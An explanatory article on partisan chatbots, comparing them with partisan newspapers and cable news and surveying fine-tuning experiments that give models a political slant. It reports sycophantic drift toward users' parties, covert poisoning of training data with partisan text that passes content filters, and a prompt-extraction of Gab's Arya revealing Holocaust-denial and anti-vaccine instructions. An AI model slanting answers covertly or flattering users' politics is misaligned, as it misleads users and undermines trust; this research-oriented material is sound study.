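# Partisan chatbots and AI tuned to inflame political audiences

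## What a partisan chatbot is and what the worry about it claims

A partisan chatbot is one whose operator has deliberately given it a political side, whether or not its users know. Its answers about tariffs or a Senate race, for example, have a slant, meaning that they favour one party through what they assert, stress or leave out. An operator could also tune the product to keep its users angry at the other party. Inflaming here means raising people's anger at or contempt for their political opponents, which is different from changing their views on policy. A chatbot might persuade someone to support a lower corporate tax without making them think any worse of people who want a higher one, or make its users despise the other side without changing any of their policy views.

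### Where a chatbot's slant comes from

A chatbot's answers come from a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can produce text itself. An operator can change these answers in several ways. The simplest is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. The operator can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on chosen examples so that its default answers change. With retrieval, the chatbot looks up documents, often on the web, and answers from them, so whoever picks the documents has some control over the answers.

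Training can also give a chatbot a slant that nobody wanted. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that the mainstream ones mostly leaned left when they answered at all. The researchers point to the training text, the largest share of which comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia.

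In other cases the user asks for the slant. A debate student who asks for the strongest Republican case on border policy is happy to get a one-sided answer, and nobody has deceived them.

In a less clear-cut case, the chatbot leans the user's way without being asked. Many chatbots show sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with and flatter the user, and many now also remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that with memory switched on, ChatGPT's answers to election questions moved slightly towards the user's party. The researchers measured slant, not flattery, so this shift is at most related to sycophancy.

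A chatbot is partisan, in the sense used here, when its operator adds slant. Gab, a conservative social media company, fine-tuned its Arya model, and Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question the Brookings researchers asked. Added slant differs from leftover slant because it is intentional, but nobody can tell that from a single answer. Metaxa and Engler (2026) add in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that companies are inconsistent about disclosing changes to their system prompts, so an outsider who notices a slant may be unable to tell whether someone put it there.

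The last case is a chatbot deliberately tuned to inflame its users. Its operator might track how long people stay, see that they stay longest after an answer that makes them furious at the other party, and train the model to give more answers like it. The usual precedent is social media, where, according to an op-ed in the Miami Herald, feeds built to hold attention rewarded moral outrage with likes and shares, so users learned to post more of it. An operator who cared only about time spent could end up with much the same product without intending to make anyone angry. A sycophantic chatbot could also have much the same effect on an angry user simply by agreeing.

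### Reading the evidence

Political scientists call the hostility at issue affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other one. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 70 and the other party 20 has a gap of 50 points. When the Brookings researchers asked Arya to rate the parties, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20. Nearly every other chatbot they tested gave both parties 50 or did not answer. Arya's ratings measure its output and are not evidence of how its users feel.

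People's political views can grow further apart even as their hostility toward the other side falls. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit, which found that the release of ChatGPT increased ideological divisions there but reduced toxicity and affective polarization. A study that measures only opinions therefore cannot show whether people got angrier.

A study that only compares users of a partisan chatbot with everyone else cannot show that the chatbot made its users angrier, because people who seek out such a product are probably more partisan to begin with. Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who talks to a slanted chatbot and who talks to a neutral one. The two groups then start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute any later gap larger than luck would produce to the chatbot. In an audit, researchers put set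 questions to a chatbot and score its answers, which shows what the chatbot tells people but not how the answers affect them.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used a 100-point thermometer. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle to ahead of about 54% of the others, and an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would move them ahead of about 69%.

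In the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races asked the same political questions from their own accounts. They did this just before the November 2026 midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, without being told which answers were which, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, the researchers used the difference between two memory-off answers as a baseline. An answer with memory on differed from one with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations more than that baseline, or about 0.1 points on the judges' 6-point range. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The effect is therefore very probably real, but small. The researchers call the analysis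 preliminary.

A change in a percentage can be reported in percentage points or as a relative increase. If support for a tariff goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting level. The relative figure becomes misleading when the starting level is tiny. In the same audit, the judges found an outright voting recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, or about 0.35%. If an update doubled that rate, a headline could truthfully report a 100% increase in chatbots telling people how to vote, even though more than 99 in 100 answers would still contain no such recommendation.

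### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and 13% get news from them, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Estimates of political use vary widely. The Princeton researchers report that between 8% and 40% of US adults use chatbots for election information, "depending on how you ask". The low estimate comes from Pew and the high one from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

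The low figure comes from a narrow question about current use for one set of elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that Pew asked 5,273 adults in mid-October whether they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections, and 8% said yes. Broader questions produce higher figures. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports an April poll of 1,000 adults in which about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves as many as 44% who do so at least occasionally.

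Estimates of chatbot use differ in large part because some include people who answer "rarely" and others don't. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. Both 9% and 25% are accurate totals, depending on whether the last group is included. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 39% had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely", a figure that also includes rare users.

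Poll questions about future use are even less reliable. Metaxa and Engler also cite a February poll in which 39% of voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. Three months later, the polling firm Change Research found in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

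The percentage also depends on whether it is based on all adults or only chatbot users. Pew's 8% of all adults are the same people as 15% of chatbot users, a figure that the local news site Fingerlakes1.com took from the detailed results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). None of these questions covers search engines well, either. Six in ten adults told Pew in February that they read the AI summaries above search results, and someone who reads one about a candidate may not think of it as using a chatbot.

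Which number to use depends on the product. A stand-alone partisan chatbot relies on people who deliberately go to a chatbot for politics, so the 8% figure seems the better guide. Slant in a general assistant or a search page would reach far more people, most of whom came for something else.

What people ask also matters, since there is little room for slant in an answer about polling hours. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report on work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined logs of conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users wanted facts much more often than judgments. These are shares of queries, so they cannot be compared with the shares of people above. In Pew's October survey, 76% of those who used chatbots for election information looked for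 candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard. About 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

### Five claims inside one worry

People who worry about partisan chatbots often have different concerns. David Bozell, who heads the conservative Media Research Center, told Fox News that the public is watching "the next phase of media bias", a complaint about slant in mainstream products. In the essay *How Chatbots became Political*, the worry is that people often adopt the opinions they meet most regularly, and that partisan chatbots would add to the polarization that many already blame on social media feeds. The Miami Herald op-ed is about hostility. Splitting the worry into five claims helps because each needs its own evidence and some could be true while others are false.

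1. Someone can build such a system. For slant, Arya goes a good way towards showing this. For inflaming it shows little, since an operator would need a model that reliably makes people angrier, and quiz answers cannot reveal whether a model does that.

2. People would use it. Here the evidence pulls both ways. The Brookings researchers note that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. On the other hand, Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a paper by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. In Verasight's poll 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate. People may of course trust one product and spend their evenings with another, so figures on actual use would count for more than stated preferences.

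3. It would change its users' views. Experiments with random assignment can test this directly, but a result from the laboratory does not carry straight over to an election. MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall* reproduces a caution from one of the researchers in the field. Berinsky says that AI shifted attitudes more than traditional advertisements did in a controlled conversation, and that nobody has yet solved the "delivery problem" that lies between this and deciding an election. Voters have to turn up for the conversation.

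4. It would raise hostility between parties. This needs a measure of feeling, such as the thermometer, taken from people whom chance assigned to the chatbot. Evidence for the third claim cannot stand in for it. Nor does the fourth depend on the third: a chatbot that preaches only to the converted has no views left to change, and it could still make its users angrier.

5. It would do these things more than existing media do. Suppose a chatbot raises hostility by some amount over talking to no one. If its users would otherwise have spent that hour with a partisan cable channel, the harm it adds is only the difference between the two, and the difference could be zero or even negative. Berinsky's comparison with advertisements has the right form, but it concerns attitudes and not anger. To judge this claim one first has to know how much partisan newspapers, radio and television do to their audiences.

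## What partisan newspapers, radio and television do, and how a chatbot differs

For most of the 19th century, the typical American newspaper openly supported a party. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) describes some early papers as "little more than public relations tools funded by politicians". Thomas Jefferson, as secretary of state, used State Department money to pay the editor of a paper that supported him. In 1870, 89% of the political dailies in large cities declared a party affiliation. By 1920, 62% called themselves independent, or 40% not counting those that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic".

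The three economists checked these labels against what the papers printed. They searched scanned newspapers for "slander", a word that partisan papers used to dismiss bad news. In the 1850s it appeared about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s a thirtieth as often. They also compared the coverage of two scandals that hurt Republican administrations. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, a letter came out suggesting that a congressman had sold other politicians cheap shares in a railroad-building company. Of eight papers that backed President Grant, four did not properly report the letter in the first weeks, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Their articles often called the charge a lie.

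Partisan name-calling had all but vanished from news stories by 1922, when the Teapot Dome affair broke over government leases of naval oil reserves. Some papers still slanted their coverage by leaving news out. At least three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. An audit that only counts loaded words in a chatbot's answers could miss this kind of slant.

In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall describes the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule that from 1949 required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Its defenders argued that broadcast frequencies were scarce, so the market could not guarantee that every side got a hearing. Critics said that many stations avoided controversy instead. The Federal Communications Commission repealed the rule in 1987, partly because it judged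 that Americans by then had plenty of other sources.

Talk radio and cable brought partisan news back, but the repeal of the Fairness Doctrine cannot fully explain its return. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) note in *Bias in Cable News* that MSNBC had no obvious slant for its first ten years and turned liberal around 2006 as a business strategy. Fox News, which launched in 1996, quickly gained a reputation for leaning right.

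### Why an outlet takes a side

Economists have two main explanations for slant, one about owners and one about audiences. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin use the first. In their model, an owner learns of a story that would hurt the party they favour. Printing it brings in C extra readers, each worth a − c, the advertising revenue per reader minus the cost of printing a copy. Leaving it out brings a political benefit, such as a party subsidy or personal satisfaction. The owner prints the story if C × (a − c) is larger than that benefit.

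Suppose a story that a newspaper's owner would rather suppress would draw 10,000 extra readers, each worth 2 cents. Printing it earns $200, so the owner prints it if suppressing it is worth $150 to him. In a town half the size, printing it earns only $100, so he suppresses it. Cheap wood-pulp paper lowered the cost of each copy, and growing cities raised the number of potential readers. This fits the historical record, in which independent papers gained circulation share fastest in the cities that grew most.

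The model assumes that the political benefit of slant stays the same however many readers the paper has. That makes sense for a politician's bribe but, as Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge, less sense for an editor who cares about each reader swayed, because a larger audience then also makes slant more rewarding. The owner of a widely used chatbot could well be in the editor's position, so the chatbot's size alone does not guarantee that it will be neutral.

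The other explanation comes from Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, who assumed in *The Market for News* (2005) that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. An invented example shows how this can produce slant even if no owner cares about politics. A town has 800 newspaper readers, half on the left and half on the right, and each copy of a paper costs 50 cents to produce. Each reader would pay up to $1.00 for a neutral paper, $1.20 for one that leans their way and 60 cents for one that leans the other way.

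If the town has only one paper, it does best by staying neutral. It sells 800 copies at $1.00 and makes $400, whereas if it leaned left, it would sell 400 copies at $1.20 and make $280. If a second paper opens and both are neutral, they sell the same thing and undercut each other until the price falls to 50 cents and neither makes a profit. If one leans left and the other right, each can charge its own side $1.20 and make $280. Neither gains by going after the other's readers, because it would have to charge less than 60 cents and would make less than $80 even if it sold to the whole town.

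Competition therefore pushes the two papers apart, whereas in the owner model it pushes papers towards the facts. The split is profitable because it protects the price each paper can charge, so an outlet that earns money only from advertising has less reason to copy it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, someone who reads both papers can still piece together a fairly accurate picture.

In 2010, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested whether owners or readers determine the slant of American daily newspapers. They measured slant by counting phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. They then compared each paper's slant with the politics of its city and with the slant of papers the same owner had in other cities. Readers' politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and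 the owner's identity for far less.

Cable may be different. It has too few channels for the same test, but Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News would have drawn its largest audience with a much more centrist slant than it had. Fox could have had a political motive for its slant, or a business reason that their model doesn't include, such as advertisers paying more for loyal viewers.

It is also unclear whether chatbot users want their views confirmed. Hall and two colleagues showed Americans chatbot answers to contentious political questions. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse held for Democratic-slanted answers. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest. If people value a neutral answer more than one that favors their side, neither newspaper in the example gains by taking a side. However,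 survey ratings may not match what people use, and partisan cable channels have found large audiences.

### What partisan media did to votes and beliefs

The evidence on newspapers is mostly about turnout. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2008) used the opening and closing dates of US dailies from 1869 to 2004 and found that each additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. They found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' vote shares.

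Fox News did change votes. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns that had the channel by 2000 with similar towns nearby that did not. They could do this because cable companies added Fox at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox was available. Those towns had shown no such extra shift between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before the channel reached them, which suggests that they were not already moving right faster than the others. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes.

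A small change in a town's vote can reflect a large effect on the people who watched a channel. Suppose a new channel attracts 10% of a town's voters, and half of them would have voted Republican anyway. The channel can win over at most 5% of the town's voters, so if the Republican share rises by half a percentage point, it has persuaded a tenth of the viewers it could have won over. DellaVigna and Kaplan call this fraction the persuasion rate. For Fox News, they estimate it at 3% to 8% if viewers include anyone who remembers watching in the past week, and at 11% to 28% if they include only people whose diaries show at least one full half-hour. Anyone comparing a chatbot with Fox News would first have to decide who counts as a user.

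Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the places the study had treated as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. Using corrected data, they estimated an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points, which is smaller but still positive.

Their own study relied on channel numbers. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65, and a channel's number depended heavily on when the local cable system happened to add it. People watched Fox for about 2.5 more minutes a week where its number was one standard deviation lower. Among those whose viewing changed for this reason, the extra minutes raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points. Satellite subscribers, who see the same line-up everywhere, did not watch more Fox in places where it had a low cable number, so local taste does not seem to explain the result. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

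Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate that, without Fox, the Republican presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The later figures deserve less confidence than the 0.3 points because they extrapolate from a few minutes of viewing to a whole channel. The model also has a feedback loop, in which viewers drift towards a channel's politics, come to like it more and watch more of it. Even so, Yurukoglu called the resulting rise in public polarization "fairly modest" in an interview for the American Economic Association's *The partisan news effect on politics* (2017). This polarization is in political positions, and neither study of Fox measured how voters felt about the other party.

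The best evidence here on beliefs and feelings is a randomized trial by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. They recruited 763 regular Fox viewers who were willing to watch CNN for money. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 got $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020, and the other 459 got no such offer. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they quizzed the paid group on what CNN had shown and that its members averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15, so most of them were watching.

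After about four weeks at an average of 5.8 hours a week, the paid group was 7 points more likely than the others to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Donald Trump's rating on the feeling thermometer fell by 3 points. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that views on policing, climate change and race barely moved. Two months later, most people were back on Fox with their old opinions. The researchers found no effect on vote choice, but the trial was too small to detect a shift of half a point.

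The researchers attribute this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each channel reports what suits its side and leaves out much of the rest. For instance, CNN gave far more time than Fox to Trump's failures on Covid, and Fox gave more to his diplomatic deals in the Middle East. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, reports that committed partisans who saw hostile news learned from it and became more moderate on the topics it covered. One theory had predicted that they would hold firmly to their existing views.

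The trial provides less evidence about hostility. The viewers became a little cooler towards Trump, but Lempinen reports that their trust in Biden did not increase. The gap between people's feelings towards the two sides can shrink because they like their own side less, even if they don't like the other side more. Because the paid group watched more CNN and less Fox at the same time, the trial also cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

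### Outrage as a genre

The political scientist Jeffrey Berry and the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj, both of Tufts University, studied outrage talk, the part of partisan media that comes closest to inflaming its audience. They define it as political speech that uses theatrical tactics, such as personal attacks, mockery, belittling and slippery-slope arguments, to provoke anger, fear or moral indignation. *From Incivility to Outrage* (Sobieraj and Berry, 2011) examined ten weeks of talk radio, cable news, blogs and newspaper columns from 2009 and, according to The Journalist's Resource, identified 13 common forms of outrage. Tufts Now's *Left is Mean but Right is Meaner* (2011) reports that commentators across the political spectrum used outrage, but that it was measurably worse on the right.

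Outrage can also sell. Berry told Tufts Now (2013) that Fox's ratings rose after Barack Obama won the 2008 election because "they had a better product to sell". Obama's win gave the channel a villain in office. A chatbot's operator could easily copy the channel's tactics by listing them in a system prompt.

Counting outrage in broadcasts cannot show whether the audience gets angrier, and an audit of a chatbot has the same limit. So the evidence that older media affect votes and beliefs is fairly strong, but the evidence that they increase hostility is much weaker.

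### What changes when the outlet is a chatbot

The most direct comparison would repeat the Fox-to-CNN trial with a chatbot. Researchers could pay regular viewers of a partisan channel to spend some of those hours with a chatbot on the same side, pay others to spend them with a neutral chatbot, and leave a third group alone. Comparing the groups would show how much the chatbot adds to or reduces the channel's effect. The trial would not show which features of a chatbot matter, though, some of which suggest a stronger effect than the channel's and others a weaker one.

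A talk radio host has to choose topics and arguments that suit a large audience, but a chatbot can tailor its replies to one person. It can bring up rent with a tenant and property tax with a homeowner, or keep returning to a grievance the user mentioned last week. Hall adds that people treat AI as an adviser rather than a broadcaster, which may make them more open to its political cues. Both differences should make a chatbot better at persuading and inflaming people. To test whether tailoring adds anything, researchers could give some people replies written for them and others replies written for a stranger on the same issue, then compare the effects.

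Chatbots also write new text on demand. A cable channel is unlikely to make a segment about one town's school board, but a partisan operator's chatbot can produce a slanted account of it in seconds. In Stanford University's *Why we can’t stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin says that generative AI makes posts designed to provoke anger easier and faster to produce.

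A partisan chatbot can't omit a scandal as easily as a partisan channel can, because users can ask about it. The chatbot then has to give a false answer, evade the question or tell them about it. This protects only people who have heard of the scandal elsewhere. A good test would let people question a slanted chatbot freely for a few weeks, then quiz them on facts that its side would rather hide.

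Unlike a television program, a chatbot can answer a person's objections, which ought to make it more persuasive with people who disagree. But users can also get around its slant by asking for the other side's best case or by pushing until a sycophantic model agrees with them. Researchers could compare a conversation with a page of text that makes the same claims. They should measure anger as well as opinion, since a chatbot that answers objections patiently might change people's minds while also calming them down.

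Broadcasts are public, so rivals can mock them and researchers can compare them, as Broockman and Kalla did with Fox and CNN. A private conversation with a chatbot has no outside listener to catch a false claim, so the claim may last longer. But privacy could also limit anger, since there is no crowd to reward the user's outrage. Randomly assigning people to a private chat or to one their friends can read would help show how much the crowd matters.

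Most viewers know roughly where Fox News and MSNBC stand, but a chatbot's users can see little of where its slant comes from. Hidden slant should be more persuasive, because people can't discount a bias they don't know about. However, the evidence from cable news suggests that knowing about a slant may protect people less than one would hope. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that Fox's slant should have been clear by 2000, and its effect was no smaller in 2004. Showing people the same slanted answers with and without a label disclosing the slant would measure how much the label protects them.

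Cost affects how many partisan chatbots there are more than how strongly each one affects its users. An operator who adapts an existing model needs no printing press or deal with cable companies, and serving one more user is cheap. Small groups that could never have run a television channel can therefore run a chatbot. Training a leading model from scratch is still very expensive, so most of the small products will probably depend on a few large companies. John Burn-Murdoch argues in a *Financial Times* column, quoted in the Language Log post *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), that chatbots may turn out more like radio and television, which favoured elite voices, than like social media. Counts of partisan chatbots and their regular users would show whether low costs matter much in practice.

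One chatbot company can also serve both sides. In the invented town, a lone paper stayed neutral because leaning left would have driven away readers on the right. A chatbot that leaned left for one reader and right for the next could charge all 800 readers $1.20 and make $560, more than the neutral paper's $400. The company would lose its main commercial reason to stay neutral, and its readers would have no rival paper at the newsstand to compare the chatbot with. The company would still risk two users comparing their answers. Researchers can make the same comparison using accounts that differ only in their owners' politics. The Princeton audit found a small shift when ChatGPT's memory was on, which suggests that this kind of personalization was slight in November 2026.

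Viewers of the same partisan show hear the same story on the same night and can be angry about it together the next day. Chatbot users each get different answers, so they have less of a shared story and fewer shared villains. If anger at the other party depends on feeling part of a group, a chatbot should be worse than a show at producing it. Researchers could test this by giving groups of friends either the same slanted answers or different ones, letting them talk, and then measuring how they feel about the other party.

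A chatbot also has no host whose life story and old feuds users can follow. In Pacific Standard's *Why Are TV's Talking Heads So Angry All the Time?*, Sobieraj discussed the oddly intimate bond between talk radio hosts and their listeners. The lack of a host probably makes a chatbot less inflaming, although an operator could give it a name, a voice and a temper. Researchers could measure how much a host contributes by giving users the same words from a plain chatbot and from a character they have known for weeks.

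Perhaps a chatbot's biggest handicap is that users normally have to start the conversation. Television keeps playing without any input, and people often watch for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that the nonpolitical attractions of partisan channels lead people to form habits of watching ones whose slant they don't fully share. These are the viewers a channel can still persuade. Channel position had a similar effect, because people watched a little more Fox when it was easy to find.

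Few people come across a stand-alone partisan chatbot by accident. A general assistant does reach people who came for something other than politics, but politics usually comes up only when they ask about it. Researchers could use conversation logs to measure how often political slant appears in answers about something else, such as a recipe or a tax form, and how often the chatbot brings up politics first.

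## Three ways to give a chatbot a political side, and the products that used them

An operator who wants a partisan chatbot usually takes an existing model and slants it by fine-tuning, writing a system prompt or choosing the documents it retrieves. Companies have released chatbots to the public using each of these methods, with very uneven results.

### Fine-tuning on partisan text

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, should come next, using billions of numbers stored inside it. To fine-tune the model, an operator supplies extra examples, often questions with the answers the operator wants, and a training program adjusts the numbers to make similar answers more likely. The change affects every later conversation, and the operator doesn't have to supply the examples again.

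In an early demonstration in 2023, David Rozado, a researcher at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, fine-tuned a close relative of ChatGPT to favour right-wing views and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. He had already given ChatGPT 15 political tests, and its answers leaned left on 14 of them, according to the Manhattan Institute (2023), the think tank that published his findings. He wanted to show how easily someone could produce the opposite. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he says the views he wanted it to favour included Christian morality, low taxes and opposition to drug legalization. He used only about 5,000 examples and spent about $300, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Researcher builds RightWingGPT to highlight potential bias in AI systems*.

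The $300 covered computing time, but not Rozado's own work or the cost of running the model for other people. Rozado could not afford to run it for others, so RightWingGPT never became a public product. An operator with users has to pay for the computing behind every answer, which soon costs more than the training.

Rozado later built two opposing models from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. He trained LeftWingGPT on about 34,000 passages from left-leaning writers and magazines such as *The New Yorker*, and a new RightWingGPT on about 32,000 passages from right-leaning sources, including *National Review*. Training the two cost about $2,000, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. Rozado reports in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) that their scores on four political tests moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, scored nearer the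 centre, so an operator can also use the technique to reduce slant.

A model might pick the conservative option in a quiz and still write like any other chatbot when asked an ordinary question. To check for this, Rozado asked for policy recommendations and had another AI model label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he reports that both partisan models mostly recommended what their intended side would.

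Rozado relied on OpenAI's models, but a company that rents out a model can refuse a customer. An operator can avoid this by using an open model, which anyone can download. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a team that gave two such models, LLaMA and Mistral, left- or right-leaning views. Their method makes only small adjustments to a model, which is quicker than reworking all of it. The New York Times also customized its own liberal and conservative chatbots in 2024, using millions of posts from Reddit and Parler, according to beSpacific's *See how easily AI chatbots can be taught to spew disinformation*.

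### How far the training spreads

Someone who fine-tunes a chatbot on immigration may also change its answers about guns or vaccines. Chen, He and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Llama-2-7B, each time using up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic. Before training, they removed questions that also touched on the other five topics.

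GPT-4 then labelled each model's new answers as left, neutral or right. The bias score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. Before training, 4.8% of GPT-3.5's answers about science leaned right and 56.5% leaned left, a score of about −0.52. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 40.5% of its science answers leaned right and 6.0% leaned left, a score of about +0.35. The same training moved its economics score from −0.78 to +0.84.

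Llama-2 was less predictable. When the researchers trained it on right-leaning answers about immigration, the right-leaning share of its answers about guns fell from 46% to 27%. They also gave both models the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a popular quiz, and used a different AI model to judge the answers. Depending on the topic, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5's score by 0.63 to 0.89 but Llama-2's by only 0.03 to 0.34.

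A hundred left-leaning answers about gender were enough to push Llama-2 close to the left end of the scale on economics and race. A thousand partisan answers still shifted it when the researchers mixed them into a set of 52,000 ordinary ones. Someone who slipped a little partisan material into a company's training data might therefore slant a chatbot that the company wanted to keep neutral. Kristina Lerman, one of the researchers, names political parties and individual activists among the possible manipulators in Blumenthal (2024), *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*

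The percentages probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Chen and colleagues' template for collecting answers asks for one that reflects "a distinct political ideology", so the models were prompted to take a side. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, though its grades agreed fairly well with those of three human raters, at about 0.7 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

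A more recent experiment used a newer model and much milder training material. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were dry and academic and mentioned no parties or politicians, but leaned consistently right or consistently left. An AI judge scored the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, on a 100-point scale. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the scores about 19 points to the right on average, and training on the left-leaning ones moved them about 17 points to the left. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

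All of this training material passed OpenAI's screening for harmful content, so a company that sells fine-tuning can't rely on such a filter to catch customers who are making partisan chatbots. Some customers might not know they are making one. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 workplace questions whose answers treated individual complaints as signs of structural problems, and the model moved left almost as far as it had with the left-leaning economics material.

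Graham and colleagues think the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then writes as that person on every subject. In ordinary text, people who praise free markets often oppose environmental rules too, so the model would have learned to connect the two. This would explain why a model trained on snobbish answers about classical music moved right on several subjects but left on the environment, roughly as a grumpy professor might. But the researchers leave the cause open, and simple word association may account for part of the effect. The models with right-leaning training also chose physical directions such as right and clockwise 54% of the time, up from 47%.

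The effect was much smaller in an open model, Gemma-3, which moved 4 points right or 9 points left. It also weakened when the training answers had the friendly tone of a normal chatbot. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. These results and those for Llama-2 suggest that the effects of partisan training often spread to other topics, but that an operator can't know how far without testing the finished model.

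### Gab's Arya

Gab opened its chatbot service in early 2024 with almost 100 characters, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. The default was Arya. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that when someone gave Arya a prompt designed to reveal its instructions, the response included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines". Chatbots sometimes generate false lists of instructions. If this one was accurate, at least part of Arya's slant came from its system prompt. Arya's responses to WIRED, which published Gilbert's article, also included the claim that Trump had won the 2020 election.

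Gab is open about Arya's politics. Its founder, Andrew Torba, told users in an email that Arya was the only model to test consistently in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass, according to *Gab AI*, a critical account by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism. The group adds that Gab has not said publicly how it trained or fine-tuned the model.

The Brookings researchers tested Arya in 2025 with the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from Pew. They asked each question in a new chat, had the chatbot generate three answers and entered the most common one. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both the social and the economic scale of the Political Compass. Its answers to Pew's quiz placed it among "faith and flag conservatives", the group furthest to the right. The researchers attribute these results to fine-tuning, although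 Gilbert's article suggests that instructions may have contributed.

Arya's three answers didn't all match on 34 of the 80 questions (42.5%), and sometimes all three were different. It also garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Its answers were still conservative on almost every question, so many of the mismatches may have been between answers on the same side, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". The researchers don't give the same rate for the mainstream chatbots, so it's hard to say how unusual Arya was.

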